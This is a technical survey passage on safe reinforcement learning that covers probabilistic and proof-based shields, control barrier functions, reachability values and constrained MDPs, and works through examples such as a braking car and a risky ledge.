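When every action carries some risk, a shield that enforces an invariant has nothing left to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare the actions with each other instead. Let v(a) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action a, and let v* be the smallest of these values in the current state. The shield allows a if

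δ · v(a) ≤ v*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action available. If the Road fails once in a million runs, the Ledge is 20,000 times as risky, so with any δ above 1/20,000 the shield blocks the Ledge and allows the Road.

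Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots and must avoid ghosts. They learned the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes and computed the probability of being caught within the next ten steps. A longer horizon would have magnified errors in the learned model. It can also make it useless to compare the risks of different actions, because the probability of a violation over an endless run is often 1 for every action. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

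| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the score but produced no wins. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The shield for this maze took about five and a half hours to compute on one processor core, even though Jansen and colleagues had left the dots out of the safety model, which reduces the model of a typical maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². In a second test, a forklift had to avoid other vehicles in a warehouse. The share of successful episodes rose from 16 to 71 per cent when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest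 the exit.

The threshold δ limits the risk of each choice relative to the best alternative, but not the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such shields guarantee no particular level of safety. For example, an agent might face ten optional risks of 10 per cent each, followed by an unavoidable risk of 10 per cent. Before each option, the lowest achievable probability of a violation is 0.1 if the agent declines and 0.19 if it accepts. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows it to accept, since 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. An agent that accepts all ten violates the rule with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69 per cent.

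Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can fully repair this. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B, each with one harmless and one fatal action, and the permitted probability of a fatal outcome is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to be fatal. When an agent in A proposes the fatal action, the shield cannot determine what the same policy would have done in B. Allowing the fatal action in both rooms therefore permits an unsafe policy, while blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

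A similar example exists for every permitted probability strictly between 0 and 1. When the permitted probability is 0, however, the fatal action is unacceptable in A regardless of what happens in B. A shield can therefore enforce an invariant one step at a time without blocking any policy that satisfies it. Whether a policy satisfies a nonzero limit also depends on what it would do in runs that did not happen.

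Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their pessimistic shield treats unobserved branches as the worst case, which makes it safe, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a classical shield. Another shield starts with only the safest actions and uses recorded runs to add permissions, checking before each addition that the total risk stays within the limit. It is also safe and allows much more, but it may need many recorded runs, and early permissions can rule out more useful ones later.

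### Shields derived from proofs

A safety game needs a finite list of states, but the position and speed of a physical machine vary continuously. Proof-based methods work with the equations of motion instead. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes how an engineer models the system, writes a control program and proves that the program keeps the system safe. The proof then determines which actions a learner may take.

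Fulton and Platzer did this in 2018 with ModelPlex, a method that derives run-time monitors from such proofs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes two ways to use the monitors. The simpler one filters the policy's actions only after training. The other also applies the monitors during training, and the early feedback on unsafe actions made learning converge considerably faster.

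Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) automate more of the work in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a trained neural network, which is too complicated to verify directly, and use a search procedure to find a much simpler program that roughly imitates it. For a pendulum balanced upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, the program is one line that returns the control −12.05η − 5.87ω.

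A solver then looks for an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe states for the pendulum under this simple program. If the solver finds no invariant for the whole set of starting states, the procedure shrinks the set until the solver succeeds, then writes another program for a starting state that the first program does not cover. The final controller switches between the programs.

At run time, the network chooses each action as long as the predicted next state lies inside the invariant. Otherwise, the simple program chooses the action for that step. The network itself does not have to be proved safe, because the program can always keep the system inside the invariant.

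Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 simulated control problems, running each problem 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The unshielded networks broke the safety rule in eight of the problems, between 8 and 371 times each, and the shields prevented all these violations. When the pendulum had to stay within 30 degrees of upright, the unshielded network failed 41 times. With the shield, the simple program overrode only 414 of 5 million decisions. The shield added 2 to 10 per cent to computing time on 14 problems, and 21 per cent on an 18-variable oscillator where the network often moved towards the unsafe region.

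One could also discard the network and use only the verified program, but this reduces performance. When balancing a pole on a cart, the program alone took 1,913 steps on average to settle, compared with 681 for the shielded network.

### A hypersonic vehicle on a grid

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies a finite shield to a continuous system. The simulated vehicle cruises at 35 kilometres and 2,500 metres per second, about eight times the speed of sound. Its state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The agent chooses one of five angles of attack and one of four throttle settings, which gives 20 actions.

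To prevent physical failure, the invariant requires air pressure on the vehicle, structural load and heating to stay below their limits, and speed to stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15. Rastgoftar also defines a "safety box" around the cruise condition, within 8 kilometres of the cruise altitude, 800 metres per second of the cruise speed and 5 degrees of the cruise flight-path angle. The vehicle may leave this box, but the reward encourages it to return.

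Rastgoftar obtains a finite model by dividing the state space into about 10,000 cells and picking one representative state in each. The fixed-point algorithm then prunes cells instead of states. For each cell, it simulates one time step of every action from the representative state, and rejects an action if the next state breaks a hard limit or falls in a cell already removed. It removes any cell with no remaining action. Each surviving cell keeps between 1 and 20 allowed actions, with fewer near the limits.

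The agent then learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each cell. Rastgoftar uses the list of allowed actions to restrict both the agent's choices and these estimates. Otherwise, a cell could look valuable because of an action the agent is not allowed to take there.

In the description of the simulation, the pruning instead removes cells from which the vehicle cannot reach a designated goal set. This criterion is stronger because it combines the invariant with a liveness property. The first criterion would keep a cell from which the vehicle could fly safely forever but could not reach the goal, while this one would remove it.

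The published result is a single simulated flight that starts with the flight-path angle outside the box. The vehicle levels out, returns to the box and stays there without breaking a hard limit. Rastgoftar says the allowed actions keep it in the box, but they protect only the hard limits, so the learned policy must be what keeps it there. One flight with no unshielded comparison shows that the method can work, but not how often it fails or how much the shield contributes.

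A guarantee for the grid may also not hold for the vehicle, because the procedure checks each cell only at its representative state, and another state in the same cell may respond differently to the same action. If the 10,000 cells divide the four variables evenly, each variable has ten intervals, and each cell spans 1.6 kilometres of altitude. Air density changes by about a fifth over that distance, and the pressure on the vehicle changes with it. An action that is safe in the middle of a cell may therefore break a limit at its lower edge. The training procedure includes a rule for restarting after a hard limit is broken, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee covered the continuous system.

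### Transitions missing from the model

The same objection applies to every shield, because the proof holds only for the model. Suppose the engineer's abstraction of the ledge example omits the transition from the Ledge to Ice. In the model, the Ledge then always leads to Goal, so the shield allows it, but one run in fifty still ends in Pit. Likewise, if the tank's inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102.

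The opposite error, including a transition in the abstraction that never happens, is less serious because it can only make the shield stricter. Wrong probabilities do not affect a classical shield, which does not use them, but they can cause a probabilistic shield to allow or block the wrong actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that some model of unsafe actions is unavoidable. In their game, an observation that contradicts the abstraction leads to a "paradise state", where the controller wins regardless of what it does next. This works for the proof, which covers only environments that fit the abstraction. In operation, however, the shield stops restricting the agent just when its model is shown to be wrong. An engineer would do better to treat such an observation as an alarm and switch to a backup controller.

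To avoid errors caused by a grid, the finite model can include a transition to every cell that the system could reach from any point in the current cell, so that no real transition is missing. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool that computes shields on grids, comes with a theorem that a shield for the finite model is also a shield for the continuous system. However, large cells then have many possible successors, so the shield may block safe actions unless the grid is fine.

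Zhu and colleagues allow for modelling errors by adding a bounded disturbance to the equations. They estimate the bounds by fitting a normal distribution, which has no bounds, so disturbances larger than the estimate remain possible. When the environment changes in a known way, they compute a new shield and keep the old network. After they lengthened the pole on the cart by 15 centimetres, the network failed 3 times in 1,000 runs, and a new shield prevented all 3 failures with 8 interventions.

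Other work estimates the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its shield for a whole set of models that contains the true one with high confidence. This handles uncertain probabilities, but not necessarily missing transitions. For example, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each possible transition an interval of probabilities and every other transition a probability of zero, so the guarantee still depends on knowing which transitions exist.

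A model can also be checked while the system runs. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use ModelPlex to produce a second kind of monitor, which compares each observed transition with the model's equations. It can detect an error that nobody foresaw, but only after the system has departed from the model. Detecting the error is useful if a safe action is still available then. In the ledge example, the monitor would detect the missing transition when the agent landed on Ice, where every action leads to Pit.

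## Enforcing an invariant in a continuous system: barrier functions and reachability

A car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car has not crashed yet, but it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second even if it brakes fully right away.

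In general, a car at speed v with maximum braking a needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/2a metres. It can avoid the wall exactly when its distance x is at least that long. The largest controlled invariant set is therefore

x ≥ v²/2a.

This formula covers every combination of distance and speed, including those that fall between the points of a grid.

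The car's margin is h = x − v²/2a. With a = 5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, h is 10 metres if the wall is 50 metres away and −10 metres if it is 30 metres away. While the car brakes at the full rate a, it gets closer to the wall by v metres per second, but its stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so h stays constant. If it brakes at a weaker rate b, h falls by v(1 − b/a) metres per second.

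### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The margin h is an example of a control barrier function, which is non-negative exactly on a set of safe states and may fall only at a limited rate. In discrete time, each step from s to s′ must satisfy

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

The proof that this preserves h ≥ 0 takes two lines:

- If h(s) ≥ 0, then h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s) ≥ 0, because 1 − α is not negative.
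- By induction, if h(s₀) ≥ 0, then h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ h(s₀) ≥ 0 at every step t.

The proof works only if every state where h ≥ 0 has an action that meets the condition. For the car, full braking always meets it because it keeps h constant.

The number α determines how early the car has to brake. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Its margin is 10 metres, and coasting reduces it by 2 metres per step. With α = 1, the car may coast for five steps and must then brake fully. With α = 0.1, it may lose only a tenth of its margin, or 1 metre, in the first step, so it must immediately brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared. Both settings protect the same set of states, but the smaller α makes the car brake earlier and more gently.

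At 30 metres, the margin is −10 metres and no action meets the condition. With α = 0.1, the next margin would have to be at least −9 metres, but full braking only keeps it at −10. Other systems can recover from a negative margin, as when a drone below its minimum height climbs. The condition then requires the drone to make up at least a fraction α of the shortfall at each step.

Control engineers often use a continuous-time version. Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, give it for systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the control input. Their h is negative in safe states. With the sign reversed to match the car, some available u must satisfy

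dh/dt ≥ −κ(h),

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. If κ(h) is simply h, measured per second, the condition for the car becomes b ≥ a(1 − h/v). At a margin of 10 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, this again gives 2.5 metres per second squared. As the margin approaches zero, the required braking approaches the maximum.

Sun and colleagues' own method applies a similar condition to policies instead of states. It limits expected total cost and restricts each training update so that a policy within the limit stays within it. They call this forward invariance too, but the invariant set contains policy parameters. If the limit allows 0.01 crashes per run, a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs can stay inside that set throughout training.

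### Changing the learner's action as little as possible

A shield for a finite model can list the allowed actions, but a steering angle or braking force has infinitely many possible values. A barrier filter instead solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If the learner proposes u₀, the filter looks for the control input u that

minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −κ(h) and the limits of the actuators.

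For systems of the form above, dh/dt is linear in u. If the actuator limits are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), which standard solvers handle quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety-Critical Systems*. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) applied it to reinforcement learning in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, where a barrier function corrects the actions of a model-free learner.

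If we write the barrier condition as p·u ≥ q and leave out the actuator limits, the solution is

u = u₀ + max(0, q − p·u₀) p / ‖p‖².

When the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the second term is zero and the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter moves the action to the nearest point on the edge of the permitted region. For the car with a 10-metre margin, it replaces coasting with braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, but leaves a proposal to brake at 3 unchanged.

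The filter works only if h takes account of what the brakes can do. Suppose an engineer uses the distance x as the barrier function, since x ≥ 0 means the car hasn't crashed. Then dh/dt = −v, which doesn't contain the braking rate b, so p in the formula above is zero. If the car is already too fast for the condition, no choice of b at that instant can satisfy it. The filter also needs a model of the dynamics, given by f and g. Because a digital controller holds each action until its next update, the continuous-time condition is only approximate between updates unless the engineer leaves a margin.

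Corrections also affect learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that a non-differentiable hard override blocks the gradient used to train the policy. As with a post-posed shield, the learner cannot distinguish between proposals that the override turns into the same action.

Their alternative executes a mixture of the learner's action and a safe fallback action,

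(1 − λ) · learner's action + λ · fallback action,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. With λ = 0.5, a proposal to coast and a fallback of full braking give 2.5 metres per second squared. The learner's proposal still influences the result whenever λ is below 1, and random exploration shrinks near danger, because the mixture multiplies its variance by (1 − λ)². However, Cao and colleagues derive λ from a tolerated probability of an unsafe action and a linear approximation of the margin. The mixture alone therefore gives a weaker guarantee than the barrier condition.

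### Reachability values

For the car, a little geometry was enough to find h. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing such a function. It starts from a simpler one, ℓ(s), which measures the margin at a single moment. For the car, ℓ is just the distance to the wall. The value of a state is the worst margin on the trajectory from that state when the agent makes this worst margin as large as possible:

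V(s) = max over policies of [ min over all t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ].

Braking fully maximizes the car's smallest distance to the wall. That distance is then the one at which the car stops, x − v²/10, so V is the margin h from before. A negative value measures how far past the wall's position the car would stop. With deterministic dynamics, the states where V ≥ 0 form the largest controlled invariant set.

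V also satisfies a one-step equation, which a learning algorithm can use:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

In words, the worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst margin after the best available action. The corresponding equation for a policy's expected cost in a CMDP adds instead:

V_c(s) = c(s) + γ E[V_c(s′)].

Cumulative cost and reachability value measure different things about a run. Suppose one robot strays a metre over a line for a single step and another stays a metre over it for 50 steps. If the cost of each step is the distance over the line, their undiscounted costs are 1 and 50, but both have a worst margin of −1 metre. If two other robots clear the line by 10 centimetres and by 10 metres, both costs are zero, but the worst margins are 0.1 and 10 metres. Reachability values can therefore show a learner how close a run came to a violation before any violation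 has happened.

The one-step equation has a defect, because it can have false solutions. If ℓ is never below −100, then V = −100 at every state satisfies it, so a learner that starts from this guess never improves on it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, added a discount factor. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use the resulting equation with the opposite sign, so that positive numbers mean a violation. In the car's convention it is

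V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

This update is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most ε at every state, they differ by at most γε after one update. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting guess, and this solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

The discounted value is too optimistic, however, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst margin. A car 37 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second overruns by 3 metres, so its true value is −3. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, its discounted value is about +2, which wrongly puts the car in the safe set. With γ = 0.999, the setting Li and colleagues use in their flight-control tasks, the discounted value is about −2.5.

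Classical methods compute V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid for the car's two variables has 10,000 points, while one for a quadcopter model with 14 variables has 10²⁸. This growth is the main reason to train a neural network to approximate V or h instead.

### What a learned barrier no longer proves

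The two-line proof requires the barrier condition to hold at every state in the set. A network trained on a finite sample of states may violate the condition elsewhere, and one such state is enough for a trajectory to leave the set. Unless someone verifies the network, its output is only an estimate of the margin.

Suppose the car's network learns a safety boundary that would be correct if the brakes could slow the car at 6 metres per second squared. At a speed of 20 metres per second, that boundary implies a stopping distance of 33 metres, so the network classifies a car 35 metres from the wall as safe, with a margin of 1.7 metres. The true margin is −5 metres, and the car hits the wall at 7 metres per second even with full braking.

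A bound on the network's error would restore the guarantee for such judgements. Li and colleagues prove that if the learned value is never wrong by more than ε, then a state is viable whenever its estimated margin is at least ε. In the example, the error is 6.7 metres, and a threshold of that size would have rejected the state. But the theorem assumes that ε is known, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when such a bound holds. Their experiments use a threshold of zero.

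Engineers who have a model of the dynamics can instead verify the barrier condition directly. Let r(s) = h(s′) − (1 − α) h(s) be the margin by which a policy satisfies the condition. Suppose r changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and every state in the region is within distance d of a test point. If r is at least L·d at every test point, it is non-negative throughout the region. This method is practical for the car, but a system with 14 variables would need 10¹⁴ test points at ten per variable. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by verifying a short program instead of the network.

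Without verification, the evidence has to come from tests. Li and colleagues report a "false-safe rate", the share of starting states that a method classifies as safe but from which its policy breaks the rule. This rate measures how reliable the estimate was on the tested states.

### Choosing only among certified controllers

One way to avoid a learned barrier is to give the agent only actions that preserve the invariant. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. Each action is a set of 14 feedback gains, which determine how strongly the vehicle reacts to errors in its position, velocity and so on. Engineers choose the permitted sets before training, and the agent learns when to use each one. In the braking example, the agent would choose among several braking programs that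 all stop the car in time.

The proof assumes an exact model, which the controller uses to cancel the nonlinear part of the flight dynamics. For fixed gains k, Tsai and colleagues define V(z) = zᵀP(k)z, where z is the vector of tracking errors and P(k) is a matrix. V falls whenever the errors are large, so the vehicle stays inside an ellipsoid around the planned path.

The paper concludes that safety holds for any sequence of gains, but the proof keeps the gains fixed. Each choice of gains has its own matrix P(k) and therefore its own ellipsoid. If one ellipsoid is wide and flat and another is tall and narrow, a vehicle near the tip of the first is outside the second, and the proof does not establish where it goes after a switch. A single ellipsoid that works for every choice of gains would extend the proof to changing gains.

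Tsai and colleagues tested four policies in 40 simulated flights each. The "greedy" policy always takes the action that the trained network rates highest, and the others take random actions some or all of the time.

| Policy | Average total reward | Average number of gain changes | Largest pitch angle | Unsafe flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° | 0 of 40 |
| 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° | 0 of 40 |
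| 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° | 0 of 40 |
| Entirely random | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° | 0 of 40 |

Training improved the reward, but the pitch angle hardly depended on the policy. The random policy is the most informative test, because it changed gains at almost all 1,000 steps in a flight and still broke no limit. This suggests that switching is harmless here, although random switching may miss the worst sequence. Each policy flew 40 times without a failure, which at 95 per cent confidence still allows a true failure rate of up to about 7 per cent. Since all four policies used the certified gains, the experiment does not show how much those gains contributed to safety.

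### Recovery with a learned model

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, starts with less knowledge of the dynamics. A Gaussian process learns them from experience. For each state and action, this statistical model predicts the next state as a normal distribution, which is wide where data are scarce. (Cheng and colleagues also combined Gaussian processes with their barrier program.)

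Goodall assumes that the engineer can supply a simple backup controller and an invariant set of states within which that controller keeps the system safe forever. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup controller then ran for N steps. The prediction is a series of ellipsoids that should contain the true states with high probability. If all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts instead.

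For the car, the backup controller is full braking. If the data only show that the brakes can decelerate the car at between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, the shield must allow a stopping distance of 50 metres at 20 metres per second. Once the range narrows to between 4.9 and 5.1, 41 metres is enough, so the shield can allow the agent more actions as the model improves.

The resulting guarantee is a chance constraint. The probability of a safety violation during a run is at most the sum of the risks that the shield accepts at each step. With a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.9. Checking such a small risk by random simulation with 99 per cent confidence would take about 46,000 samples per decision, so Goodall calculates the ellipsoids with formulas instead.

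The bound assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated and that the true distributions are close to normal. Goodall tested the second assumption with 5,000 simulated points per step. In one obstacle-avoidance task, the tests rejected normality at 13 of 21 predicted steps, including the last nine, so the stated probabilities are approximate there.

Goodall found no violations after training in any of ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each, but violations did occur early in training, while the model was still poorly calibrated. The learned policy remained unsafe on its own, so the shield had to stay on.

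The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables that has to hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but collected only the reward for not falling. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and its small invariant set. Even this small set required prior knowledge, because Goodall designed the backup controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics.

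### A policy that can pass on either side

Safe actions don't always form one connected range. A drone heading straight for a pillar can pass on the left or right, but if its policy averages the two actions, the drone hits the pillar. Many learned policies draw their actions from a normal distribution, which handles such choices badly because it has a single peak. Li and colleagues instead use a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action in several steps. Such a policy can give high probability to both routes and little to the space between them.

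The refinement uses two learned functions, one that estimates future reward and one that estimates the reachability value. If the reachability function indicates that the agent can still stay safe, training pushes the policy towards higher reward, but only among actions that this function also classifies as safe. If it indicates that a violation is unavoidable, training pushes the policy towards actions that make the worst violation smaller. The method assumes deterministic dynamics, and its safety depends entirely on the accuracy of the learned reachability value.

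Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated quadcopter tasks and a 16-variable model of an F-16 fighter aircraft. In a test from 500 starting states under the default settings, the three-dimensional quadcopter broke a safety limit in 2.2 per cent of episodes. The method judges whether a state is safe by comparing several candidate actions. When they raised the number of candidates from 8 to 32, they saw no violations, but the quadcopter ended further from its target.

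They also trained two simulated robots to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Over five training runs, the swimming robot's final policies exceeded the limit for an average of 0.5 steps per episode, and the running robot's for close to zero. Most violations during training came in the first 100,000 of a million steps, when the learned value was least reliable.

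## Safety as a limit on expected cost: constrained MDPs and constrained policy optimisation

The swimming robot that Li and colleagues trained exceeded its speed limit for an average of 0.5 steps per episode, so it broke an invariant. If each step over the limit costs 1 and the designer accepts an expected total cost of 1 per episode, the same policy is acceptable, because its average cost is 0.5.

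A constrained MDP builds such an allowance into the problem. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which grew out of work on queues and networks. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning later adopted the framework and used the costs to represent harm.

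### The definition, and the example solved

A CMDP is an MDP with one or more cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ and a cost limit dᵢ for each. As before, J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_Cᵢ(π) is its expected total cost of type i. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

A policy is feasible if it meets all the limits.

In the ledge example, the only cost is 1 for entering Pit. Suppose there is no discounting and the limit on expected cost is d = 0.005. If the agent takes the Ledge with probability q, its expected reward is 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q and its expected cost is 0.02q. The limit therefore allows q up to 0.25. Since the expected reward grows with q, the best policy within the limit takes the Ledge with probability 0.25 and earns 7 on average.

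Over a million runs, this agent takes the Ledge about 250,000 times and ends in Pit about 5,000 times, all within the limit. A limit of zero would prevent these falls but leave only the Road, whose reward of 6 is one unit less per run than this agent gets.

### A linear program over visits

The example has one real choice, so it is easy to solve by hand. For larger models, the standard method searches over visit counts instead of policies. The occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. With discounting, a visit at step t counts as γ^t.

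Expected reward and expected cost are then simple sums:

J(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and J_C(π) = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a).

Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because the agent can act in a state only if it has got there. If ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, the counts must satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), with the second sum over all s′ and a′.

In words, the number of actions the agent takes in a state equals the number of times it starts there plus the number of times it arrives. These equations, the reward and the cost limits are all linear in x, so the CMDP is now a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

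For the ledge example, the final states can stay out of the count, because nothing that happens there affects reward or cost. With L, R and I for the expected number of actions on the Ledge, on the Road and on Ice, the program is to maximise 10L + 6R subject to

- L + R = 1
- I = 0.02 L
- I ≤ 0.005
- L, R, I ≥ 0.

The solution is L = 0.25, R = 0.75 and I = 0.005.

Papers scale x in different ways, which can cause errors. Kushwaha and colleagues multiply it by 1 − γ, so that its entries add up to one, but leave the cost limit in their linear program unscaled. At γ = 0.99, the program as printed would allow an expected cost up to a hundred times the intended limit.

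### Why the agent needs no memory

A budget that every run must respect can force the agent to remember what it has spent. A limit on expected cost does not. Take any policy, however complicated its use of the past, and compute its occupancy measure. Then define a stationary policy that chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

This stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and expected costs, so it is enough to consider stationary policies. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite Altman's theorem that this holds for undiscounted problems in which every run ends within a bounded time, as in the ledge example. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, prove a version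 for endless runs without discounting, under some technical conditions.

The two policies have the same expected cost, but their costs in individual runs can differ. Suppose that an agent at a junction can choose A, which has a cost of 1, or B, which has a cost of 0, and that after either choice it returns to the junction with probability ½ and otherwise finishes. A policy with memory takes A on the first visit and B on all later ones. On average it uses each action once per run, so the matching stationary policy chooses A or B with equal probability at every visit. Both policies have an expected cost of 1. The policy with memory has a cost of exactly 1 in every run, while the stationary policy has a cost of 0 in a third of runs and 2 or more in two runs out of nine. The two policies are equally good in a CMDP because it evaluates policies only by their expected totals.

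### Why it may have to toss a coin

The only deterministic policies at Start are "always Road", with cost 0 and reward 6, and "always Ledge", with cost 0.02 and reward 10. "Always Ledge" exceeds the limit of 0.005, so an agent that may not randomise must take the Road. An agent that randomises between the two policies can achieve any weighted average of their expected costs and rewards, and the best feasible mixture has an expected cost of exactly 0.005.

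The optimal policy in the example is randomised with only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised optimal policies with multiple constraints. The number of constraints limits how much randomisation the agent needs. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints. If the agent visits n states and faces m cost limits, at most n + m entries of x are positive. Each visited state needs one of them, so at most m are left for extra actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives this bound for discounted problems. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for long-run averages with K constraints, the agent never needs to randomise in more than K states, provided that every deterministic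 policy eventually settles into one recurring set of states.

A controller for a machine with 10,000 states and one cost limit may thus need to choose at random in only one of them. That makes the policy simple to store, but the random choice can still determine who gets hurt. If each run of the ledge example carries a passenger, a quarter of the passengers, selected at random, take the Ledge, and the other three quarters bear no risk.

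### The price of a fall

Instead of forbidding policies over the limit, a designer can charge for the excess. Let λ ≥ 0 be the Lagrange multiplier, a price per unit of expected cost, and define the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so the best policy solves an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. In the example, the Ledge is then worth 10 − 0.02λ and the Road 6. They tie at λ = 200, which is also the fixed penalty at which the agent's choice changes.

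The dual function g(λ) is the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. It is never below the optimum of the constrained problem, because L(π, λ) subtracts no penalty from a feasible policy's return and may add a bonus if the policy's expected cost is below the limit.

| Price λ | Best action at Start | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ledge | 10 |
| 100 | Ledge | 8.5 |
| 200 | either | 7 |
| 300 | Road | 7.5 |
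| 400 | Road | 8 |

The lowest of these upper bounds is 7, which equals the best reward under the limit. This equality is called strong duality. It holds for every finite CMDP that has a feasible policy and a discounted reward, because such a problem is a linear program. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, extended the result to countably many states under suitable conditions. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove strong duality for long-run average reward in a class of models where the usual linear program is not available.

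The multiplier of 200 is the rate at which expected reward rises with d. If the designer raises d by 0.001, the expected reward rises by 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. This rate holds until d reaches 0.02, when the agent may always take the Ledge and raising d further does not increase the expected reward.

However, setting the multiplier λ is not enough to select the mixture with q = 0.25. At λ = 199 the agent always takes the Ledge, which incurs four times the permitted cost, and at λ = 201 it never does. At λ = 200 every mixture is equally good.

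### Learning the price

Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, find the policy and the price together. After each round of training, the price moves in proportion to the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. If the policy is over the limit, the price goes up, and if it is under, the price comes down.

Suppose that α = 1,000, that λ starts at zero and that the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. At first the agent takes the Ledge, which exceeds the limit by 0.015, so λ rises by 15 per round. It takes fourteen rounds for λ to pass 200, and in all of them the expected cost is four times the limit. The agent then switches to the Road, and λ falls by 5 per round. If ties go to the Road, λ settles into a cycle of 210, 205, 200 and 195, and the agent takes the Ledge in one round out of four. The expected cost averaged over each cycle equals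 the limit, but the Ledge policy is far over the limit and the Road policy has an expected cost of zero.

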